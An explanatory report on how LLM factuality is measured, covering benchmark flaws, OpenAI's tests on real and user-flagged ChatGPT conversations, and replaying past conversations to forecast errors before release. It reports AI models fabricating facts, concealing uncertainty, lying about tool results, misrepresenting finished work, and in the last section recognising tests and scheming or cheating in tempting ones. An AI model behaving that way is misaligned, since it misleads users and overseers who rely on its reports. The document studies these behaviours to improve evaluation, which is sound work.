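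FACTS Parametric shows why relevant topics aren't enough. It draws on questions that interest many users but includes only those that models still found challenging. It may well cover the right subjects, but without the easy questions, the error rate within each subject is too high, and reweighting by subject can't correct that.

The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. Models take both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience without search, and Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools. For a chatbot that searches the web by default, a memory test measures only one component of the product. Models taking AA-Omniscience are also told to answer only if they are confident. Few users give that instruction, so abstention rates may be different in ordinary use.

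### Wrong reference answers

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of models that answer correctly. Haas and colleagues compared SimpleQA's answers with the cited pages and with answers found by models that could search the web. They corrected some answers and removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions that were ambiguous or whose sources disagreed with each other or with the key. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5.

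They then gave numerical answers an acceptable range. One SimpleQA question is exactly how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and its answer is 2,111,578. Under the old grading instructions, a model that replied 2,111,532 failed. Between them, the corrected answer key and the ranges raised the score by 4.4 points, to 58.4, without any change to the model. That increase is larger than Gemini's final lead of 3.3 points over GPT-5.

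Faults like these matter more as models improve. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model's true error rate is 2%, its measured error rate will be about 7%, mostly because of mistakes in the answer key. A developer who trains the model to remove the errors caused by those mistakes will teach it falsehoods.

### Leaks and saturation

A memory test is meant to ask about facts that appeared in the model's training data, which is why FACTS Parametric draws only on Wikipedia. Contamination occurs when the test questions and answers themselves appear in that data. A model can then score well by recalling those answers while learning nothing about related facts.

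Keeping part of the set private makes contamination detectable, because a leak should raise scores only on the public part. FACTS Grounding had 860 public and 859 private examples. For a single model scoring about 84%, the best score when the benchmark launched, the gap between the two halves would have to exceed 3.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so small leaks would go unnoticed. SimpleQA Verified is entirely public, so it doesn't allow this check.

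When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The public questions had only just come out, so the models had no chance to train on them, and the result is better read as a baseline than as proof that nothing has leaked. It shows that the two sets were equally hard at launch, so if later models do better on the public set than on the private one, a leak is the likely reason. A private set isn't perfectly secret, since its questions (without the answers) go to the developer's servers whenever an outsider tests a model there.

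Saturation has been the faster process. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% in November 2025, 57% in April 2026 and 67% in September. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, fixed faulty ones and added new ones. Most models scored lower on the new version, but Fable 5.2 reached 79%. The 600 published questions can't explain that score because they are no longer in the set. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the new one leaves little room for higher scores. Other tests are saturating too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its main index because it was saturated, and gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming.

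A developer should keep a saturated set to check for regressions, even though it is no longer useful for ranking the best models. If the current version gets 97% of 1,000 questions right and a candidate gets 95%, the candidate has very probably gotten worse, and running the check takes almost no effort.

### Answers that go out of date

SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common such outdated answers are in five popular sets. They had a model pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose true answers can change, and looked up the current answers on the web on 18 and 19 July 2025. Then they compared the current answers with the answer keys and with the replies of eight models.

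| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of those | Outdated share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The paper emphasises the middle column of percentages, which runs from 24% to 64%. The last column, the product of the two before it, is the one that matters for a score on the whole set, and its figures are much less alarming. They also show that a set's age alone is a poor guide to how much it is affected. TriviaQA is the oldest of the five but the least affected, because it asks few questions whose answers change.

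Even these figures are probably too high. Human checkers judged the web lookup right in 89.5% of 105 cases. When the lookup is wrong, it will usually disagree with the answer key and make a correct key look outdated. Such errors could account for up to ten points in the column that Jiang and colleagues emphasise.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the key was old. For GPT-4o-mini this happened on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, or between 0.4% and 4.5% of a whole set. It was less common for most of the other models, and they suggest that newer models are affected more because their knowledge is more recent. If so, old keys would bias a comparison of versions against the newer one. The suggestion is sensible, but GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence for it, because the same model extracted some of the "current" answers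 from the web pages, so its answers were partly checked against its own output. Some of the matches must be spurious, since its figures on Natural Questions would mean that it gave the new answer to practically every outdated question, although it gave the current answer to only 37% of the time-sensitive questions overall.

Old documents make the problem worse. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage. When a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered without the passage, its replies matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the answer key, by 2.7 points. With the passage, they matched the key more often, by 12.2 points, because the model followed the outdated text and the test counted the resulting answers as correct.

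Builders of newer sets avoid much of this by asking about things that don't change. FACTS Parametric includes only questions about static facts and questions that name a date, such as who was US president in 1995. The answer key stays correct, but the set has no questions about who holds an office now or what a medicine currently costs. Users ask such questions, and a model with old training data is especially likely to get them wrong.

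### Whether the rankings carry over

The AA-Omniscience results give some reason to doubt that even a benchmark's ranking of models will hold for users' own questions. At launch, models from three different laboratories led in the six fields, so the best model overall wasn't necessarily the best for law or medicine. General ability was also a poor guide to results on the benchmark. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did well on the net score, while some models with much higher scores for general ability did badly.

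The ranking also depends on the scoring formula. In April 2026, on the same questions, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the highest net score and Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate. By the figures above, GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than roughly a tenth of the credit for a right one. A penalty that small is hard to defend for medical or legal questions.

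All of this compares one set of test questions with another. A direct check of whether benchmark rankings hold in real use would rank several models on a benchmark and on a random sample of graded real conversations, then compare the two rankings. GPT-5's error rate was far lower on real prompts than on SimpleQA, but a difference in one model's error rate doesn't show whether the ranking of several models would change.

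## Test sets drawn from real conversations

A developer that keeps records of users' conversations can build a test set from real messages instead of guessing what people ask. It can sample some conversations, remove identifying details, have a candidate model write a new answer to each user's message, and pass those answers to a grader. This is still an offline evaluation, because no user reads the new answers.

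The new answers can also differ from what the product would have given. OpenAI based the factuality figures in *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) on ChatGPT users' questions, but set the model's reasoning effort (how long it works on a problem before answering) to the maximum. The company also notes that its research environment may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT.

When a model can search the web, its test scores depend partly on when the test is run. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that it ran BrowseComp, a test of web research, later for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2, so the scores also reflect changes in its search system and in the internet. Stored conversations have the same problem, and a question about this week's news may make little sense six months later. Running both versions of a model on the same day makes the comparison fairer, but it can't restore the web as it was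 when the user asked.

Removing personal details can distort the results too. On representative ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its de-identification process was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. For example, if the process replaced a real company's name with an invented one, true statements about the company would look like fabrications.

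### What each way of choosing prompts can estimate

| How the developer chooses prompts | What the results can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all traffic, or from a defined part of it | The error rate in that traffic, and how a new version would change it | Errors are rare, so precise comparisons need many answers |
| From conversations that users flagged as containing errors | Whether a new version avoids known failures | The model that made those errors is at a disadvantage |
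| For difficulty or high stakes | Performance where models struggle or mistakes do most harm | The error rate says little about ordinary use |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers three such test sets. One contains prompts representative of "factuality-heavy" ChatGPT conversations, another contains conversations that users had flagged, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI warns that none of the resulting error rates reflects how common errors are in production. This applies even to the first set, because it represents only factuality-heavy conversations. If 30% of conversations were factuality-heavy, 10% of the answers in them contained an error, and the other conversations contained no errors, the error rate across all traffic would be 3%. Calling a test set representative therefore means little unless the developer specifies which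 conversations it represents.

Harder prompts are useful mainly because they produce more errors to count. Suppose a new version makes 10% fewer faulty answers than the old one. If the rate falls from 5% to 4.5% on representative prompts, a developer needs about 28,000 graded answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it falls from 40% to 36% on a hard set, about 2,300 per version are enough. But the developer then knows only that the new version is better on the hard set.

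### GPT-5 on representative prompts

For GPT-5, OpenAI tested the models on representative ChatGPT prompts and let them browse the web. A grading model, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, looked for errors. This table compares the results, taken from an OpenAI chart, with the same models' scores on SimpleQA without web access. The number of wrong claims per answer is calculated from the two rows about claims above it.

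| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that were wrong | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Wrong claims per answer | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Answers with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| SimpleQA questions answered wrongly | 46% | 40% | 52% | 47% |

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per answer but only 6% fewer correct ones, so making fewer claims explains very little of its improvement. The result was less favourable for gpt-5-main, which made 38% fewer wrong claims and 13% fewer correct ones.

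The same upgrade, from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, looks much smaller on SimpleQA. The share of wrong claims on real prompts fell by 65%, but the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly fell by only 13%. Most of that drop came from gpt-5-thinking declining to answer about 5% of the questions, whereas o3 declined almost none. The share answered correctly rose only from 54% to 55%. A developer who had looked only at SimpleQA would have badly underestimated how much the new model improved ChatGPT's answers.

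The difference may not be due to the real prompts, because browsing was on for them and off for SimpleQA. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors from memory, so better use of search could have produced the whole difference.

OpenAI's tests on LongFact and FActScore, whose prompts call for detailed answers and biographies, help separate these explanations. OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then used a browser to check the claims in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with and without browsing.

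So a large improvement was possible without web access or real users' prompts, and the type of question must also matter. A likely reason is that a model writing a long answer can leave out details it is unsure of. A SimpleQA question asks for one obscure fact, so a model that doesn't know it can only guess or abstain. OpenAI had also focused its training on complex, open-ended questions, and LongFact and FActScore are much closer to those than SimpleQA is.

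The improvement on LongFact and FActScore was also larger than the one on real prompts, where the share of wrong claims fell by a factor of 2.8. SimpleQA thus understated the improvement in ordinary use, and the long-answer benchmarks overstated it. (The grader for the long answers was o3, one of the models under comparison. If o3 was lenient towards its own mistakes, the true improvement on those benchmarks was larger still.)

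### GPT-5.2 with and without search

The results for GPT-5.2 show the effect of browsing more directly, because OpenAI reported them for de-identified ChatGPT queries both with search and without it:

| Answers containing an error | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% | −31% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | −6% |

OpenAI advertised the larger improvement, "30%" fewer responses with errors, but a business using the model without search could expect hardly any of it. Search removed 31% of GPT-5.1's faulty answers and 49% of GPT-5.2's, so GPT-5.2 had mainly become better at using search. With GPT-5, by contrast, the improvement on long answers was just as clear without browsing. The share of an improvement that comes from search varies, so a developer has to test with and without it.

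OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day as the announcement, is more modest. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, it describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. Much of the difference in tone may come from the choice of predecessor. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* gives these figures from the card:

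| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that were wrong | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

These numbers are second-hand, but the 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches OpenAI's announcement, and the 5.8% for GPT-5.2 is close to the announcement's 6.1%. They suggest that GPT-5.1 was less reliable than GPT-5 on real prompts, so part of GPT-5.2's improvement only reversed that decline. GPT-5.2 gave 34% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only about a fifth fewer than GPT-5.

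The figures for GPT-5 Thinking also differ greatly from those OpenAI had published four months earlier. By December, the claim-level rate had fallen from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the response-level rate had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, but a model update could hardly have moved the two rates in opposite directions like this. A change in the prompts, the grader, or the way the grader divided answers into claims is a more likely cause. Even though both sets of prompts were described as "representative", figures from different cards can't be combined into a trend. Comparisons between models within one card are much safer.

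OpenAI also had a model sort the prompts by subject. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These are presumably claim-level rates, since the response-level rate was several times higher. A company whose traffic has a different mix of subjects can reweight these rates, although a law firm's questions may be harder than the legal questions people ask ChatGPT.

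### Conversations that users flagged

During 2026, OpenAI's published factuality results came mostly from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors:

| New model | Compared with | Change on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web search, 9.6% fewer without |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
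| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, answers 3% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | "Slightly fewer" errors |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" errors |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.5 Instant comes from FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, which quotes OpenAI. The other figures come from OpenAI's announcement and system cards.

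GPT-5.5's two results differ because its answers contain more claims. If OpenAI used the same conversations to compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the share of faulty answers fell by about 20% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Search mattered here too, since GPT-5.3 Instant improved more than twice as much with web access as without it.

Flagged conversations are worth testing on because they contain errors that bothered users, and a developer would be embarrassed to repeat those errors in the next version. But the sample is biased in a way that makes new models look better than they are.

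### Why a new model looks better on the old one's failures

Imagine two versions that are equally reliable overall but have different weaknesses. The numbers here are invented:

| Prompts | Share of traffic | Old version's error rate | New version's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Hard for the old version | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Hard for the new version | 5% | 10% | 60% |
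| **All traffic** | | **5.3%** | **5.3%** |

The old version goes live, and users flag its errors, noticing every kind equally often. Prompts that are hard for the old version make up 5% of traffic but 57% of the flagged set. When the developer runs both versions on that set, the old version gets 35.6% of the prompts wrong and the new version 12.0%. The new version seems to have removed two-thirds of the errors, although users would see the same number of errors as before.

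This is regression to the mean, the tendency of things chosen for an extreme result to give a more ordinary one when measured again. Some of the original errors were bad luck, which is why the old version, wrong on all these prompts the first time, is wrong on only 35.6% the second time. Rerunning the old version removes this part of the effect from the comparison. OpenAI appears to do so, since its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. Rerunning doesn't remove the rest of the effect, which comes from weaknesses specific to the old version.

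The size of the remaining bias depends on how similar the two versions' weaknesses are. Let *m* be the error rate that both versions have across all traffic, *σ*² the variance of their error probabilities from prompt to prompt, and *ρ* the correlation between the two versions' probabilities. On the old version's flagged errors, the expected rates are:

old version: *m* + *σ*²/*m*

new version: *m* + *ρσ*²/*m*

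false improvement: (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*m*

In the example, *ρ* is only 0.22, which is unrealistically low for successive models from one company. If the same prompts are hard for both versions, *ρ* is 1 and the bias disappears. But if *ρ* is 0.9, with the same *m* and *σ*², the new version would still appear to make about 9% fewer errors without being any better. GPT-5.5's 3% reduction in faulty answers is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that the model's answers contained errors less often in ordinary use. Its claim-level improvement is harder to attribute to this bias.

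How strongly this applies to OpenAI's results depends on which models made the flagged errors, and the company identifies them only as "prior models". If they were all older than GPT-5.4, then neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 was tested on its own errors, and the comparison between them is fairer. GPT-5.4 might still share more weaknesses with the older models than GPT-5.5 does.

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has reported two measures for flagged conversations, which are whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Selection could explain this pattern, because each conversation was chosen for its flagged error. Training the model to fix those errors could also explain it. In either case, the measure that counts any error is the better guide to what users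 will experience.

A developer can check for the bias by collecting flagged errors from both versions, for instance during an A/B test, and running both versions on both collections. In the example above, the rates would be reversed on the new version's flagged errors, with 12.0% for the old version and 35.6% for the new one, and the apparent improvement would disappear. This check isn't available before release, so the next best option is to use errors from a model older than both versions or from another company's model.

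If a developer trains a model on flagged conversations and then tests it on the same ones, a good score may mean only that the model has learned those particular corrections. Real conversations are valuable for training as well as testing. In its work on sycophancy, for example, OpenAI used conversations representative of production data to produce a reward signal for training. A developer who uses real conversations for both purposes has to keep the test conversations separate.

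Flagged sets also depend on what users notice. Someone who asks about a city they know well will probably spot a wrong street name, while someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine may believe a wrong dose. Flagged sets may therefore under-represent the subjects on which people most need reliable answers. A separate high-stakes set helps fill this gap. On OpenAI's high-stakes set, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations by 26.8% when using the web and 19.7% without it, and FeedBagel quotes a 52.5% reduction for GPT-5.5 Instant compared with GPT-5.3 Instant. Both models improved more on high-stakes prompts than on flagged conversations, so selection by flagging can't be the only source of the improvements OpenAI reports.

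### Converting a hard set's error rate into a production rate

Although OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card against reading error rates on flagged conversations as production rates, one might hope to convert one into the other, for example by finding that errors are five times as common on the hard set and dividing by five. OpenAI's results for deception in GPT-5.2 suggest that this wouldn't work. Deception here covers answers that misrepresent what the model did or thought, including fabricated facts and citations, so it overlaps with factual error without being the same thing. OpenAI measured it on live traffic from an A/B test before full release, and on a set of prompts representative of traffic that had previously led to deception:

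| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts chosen for past deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The hard set correctly showed that deception had become less common, but the ratio of the hard-set rate to the live rate more than doubled from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. A developer who had used GPT-5.1's ratio to predict GPT-5.2's live rate from its hard-set result would have predicted 3.5%, more than twice the measured rate.

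The hallucination results in the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from flagged conversations, so they don't show how often a typical ChatGPT answer contains an error. Astra's improvement was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so the comparison between models also depends on how people use them.

*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 results, called a factuality measure based on ChatGPT queries "a great idea" and one worth generalising. That would mean running other companies' models on the same prompts, which only someone with the conversations can do. Because the conversations are private, outsiders have to substitute public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, which may not match private traffic.

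## Replaying past conversations to forecast errors before release

Deployment simulation replays real conversations to forecast a model's errors, and the developer can check the forecast after release. OpenAI published the method in June 2026 with a test on four of its own releases. The test covered deception and disallowed content, not factual errors in general, and the forecast for the category closest to factual error was badly wrong.

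### How a replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. The developer samples user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
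3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't yet tracking.
4. The developer fixes the grading instructions for every category, and a grading model applies them to the new answers. The share of answers it flags in a category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real answers, and the developer compares the two rates.

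Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a visa, and the developer sampled the second for replay. GPT-5.4 would receive the first question, GPT-5.2's answer and the second question, then write its own answer. If GPT-5.2's first answer contains a mistake, GPT-5.4 may build on it, even if it might never have made that mistake itself. The replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

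### What OpenAI tested

The test used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers in 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned.

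OpenAI limited the test to ChatGPT users who share their data, as it later did for GPT-5.6, and left out Temporary Chats, its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API through which other businesses use its models. For technical reasons it also left out conversations with file attachments. The forecasts therefore don't cover most business use, or the common case of asking questions about an uploaded report.

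OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved its software and registered new ones on 20 April. The published results use the April forecasts, which weren't strictly made before release. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, however, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them.

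### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 answers. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The forecast correlated with GPT-5.4's actual rates only slightly better than GPT-5.2's rates did, because common faults tend to stay common from one version to the next. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.88 for the forecast and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

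OpenAI tested the forecasts against that same assumption. It calculated the probability of the observed counts under each set of predictions and averaged the result over the 20 categories. The simulation scored higher in 11 categories but slightly lower on average, so the test gave no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

The simulation did better where rates had changed a lot. Its prediction was closer to the actual new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of 9 where it changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, as OpenAI argues. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and selecting the ones that did puts a baseline that always predicts no change at a disadvantage.

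OpenAI also compared the simulation with its existing test sets of difficult prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. When a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. All 13 cases concern disallowed content, because OpenAI had no comparable difficult prompts for the other categories.

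Extremism accounted for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test set showed no change, and OpenAI counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. The simulation also covers categories for which nobody has written a test set. Across all categories, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

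### The categories closest to factual error

Several of the misaligned behaviours involve telling users something untrue. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these rates per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
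| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, as the rate did triple. The fabricated-facts forecast was half of GPT-5.2's measured rate, but the actual rate rose by a fifth. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, or 195 per 100,000. Chance can't explain a miss of that size, because even with only 100,000 replayed answers, the forecast's standard error would be about 11 per 100,000. For concealed uncertainty, the forecast was a 39% rise, but the rate hardly changed.

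Averaged over the 20 categories, the previous version's rates predicted better than the simulation, but this result depends heavily on two categories. Excluding fabricated facts, where the simulation's forecast was far off, would have reversed it, and excluding lying about tools would have made the old rates' lead much larger. The average is therefore weak evidence for either method.

The same category nearly produced a misleading result. OpenAI had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a very poor predictor of GPT-5.4's rate. With the wrong number, the simulation predicted better on average than the old rates did, though not significantly (p = 0.20). OpenAI found the error after seeing the outcomes, corrected it and disclosed it.

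"Fabricated facts" is also a much narrower category than its name suggests. The grader counts an answer only if it presents something as true although the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't. If the model is merely wrong about a date, the answer doesn't count. GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 per 100,000 is about 0.27% of answers, whereas 5.8% of its answers to OpenAI's representative ChatGPT prompts contained a major factual error. The two samples of prompts differ, but fabrication in this sense probably accounts for no more than about one in twenty faulty answers.

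"Conceals uncertainty" means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete, including confident guesses that turn out to be right. A new version could therefore improve in both categories without making fewer factual errors.

OpenAI's test doesn't show whether a replay can forecast the factual error rate. Nothing in the method rules this out, and OpenAI describes it as a general technique for predicting any property of a deployed model. Factual errors are also much more common, so estimating their rate would take fewer answers. Estimating a rate of 5.8% to within a tenth of its value takes about 6,200 answers, whereas a rate of 0.27% takes about 143,000. But a grader would have to check each answer against the facts, which is slower and more error-prone than reading the model's reasoning.

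### Where the forecasts go wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new version different messages. To measure these effects separately, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. This replay used messages people had sent to GPT-5.4, so any gap between the replayed and live error rates had to come from the environment or chance. OpenAI compared this replay with the earlier one on GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of the different messages.

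The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and measured 35.2. It suspects the main cause was running the replays through different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

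OpenAI considers this good news because fixing software is easier than predicting users' behaviour. The environment may be harder to reproduce accurately for factual errors, because they depend so much on search. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave about half as many faulty answers with search as without it, so a replay in which search works slightly differently could produce a very different error rate.

One remedy is to have another model imitate the tools. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, where letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been dangerous. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. When the imitation was basic, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of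 past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, and 50% would mean the judge was guessing.

An imitated search tool could similarly help with replaying stored questions about current events. If the candidate runs the same search as the old model, the tool can return the same results, so the candidate sees what was on the web when the user asked. The stored results help less if the candidate searches for something else. OpenAI's experiment also involved coding, not factual questions.

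A developer can also correct for the environment by replaying the current model as well as the candidate. Harassment shows why this helps. GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0 per 100,000, but replaying it gave only 37.6, and replaying GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. Comparing 36.5 with the live rate of 56.0 suggests a large improvement, while comparing it with 37.6 suggests almost no change. Multiplying the old live rate by the ratio of the two replayed rates gives a corrected forecast of 54.4. The actual rate was 63.4. (OpenAI had estimated 46.6 in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so for harassment the improved software moved the forecast further from the truth.)

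This correction assumes that the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor. It reduces the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4 across all nine categories of disallowed content with published replays of both models. It improves the forecasts for harassment and hate but worsens those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

Changes in users' messages caused smaller errors. OpenAI thinks it could have reduced these errors by sampling only the most recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates varied from week to week even within one deployment.

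### The forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, OpenAI used replays of past conversations to forecast that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. It suspected that the apparent rise was a side effect of de-identification and promised to investigate. OpenAI called its replay software "still experimental" because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gave different rates from the live product.

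The suspicion was reasonable, but the earlier forecast, for GPT-5.4, was far too low in this category, so its poor record is no reason to dismiss a predicted rise.

Live answers from GPT-5.5 couldn't settle the question, because OpenAI reported in July that it had changed its software too much to compare the model's live rates fairly with the April forecasts. The estimated rate of harassment fell from 56 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, in July. The July replays found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of that drop must come from the change in method. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old measurement running after release, even when it has a better one.

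OpenAI compared replays of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with replays of GPT-5.5. It also measured how closely the GPT-5.5 replays matched that model's live rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

The replays predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of finished work. The 10% change is small compared with a typical replay error of 50%, so it is credible only if the replay distorts both models' rates about equally. OpenAI also used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't adjust for testing several categories, so chance alone could easily produce one statistically significant change.

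OpenAI wasn't worried about the increases in its forecast. It said fabricated facts were very rare overall and the grader for this category was known to have lower precision, meaning that more of the answers it flags are false alarms. When the true rate is this low, even a few false alarms matter a lot. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every thousand honest answers, it would add about 100 cases per 100,000, more than a third of GPT-5.2's measured rate. That is a good reason to distrust any predicted change in the rate of fabricated facts, whether a rise or a fall.

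OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with users. OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional test runs. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

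GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised the conventional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions, so it would presumably recognise a factual quiz too. But a model that recognises a test when asked doesn't necessarily answer it differently. GPT-5.2 classed 99.9% of its runs on AIME, a mathematics competition, as tests, but it reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in only 1.5% of runs while solving the problems. In tests designed to tempt it into scheming or cheating, it did so in 62% to 76% of runs. A factual quiz is much more like a mathematics competition than those tests, so for factuality, unrepresentative questions are probably a bigger problem than test awareness.

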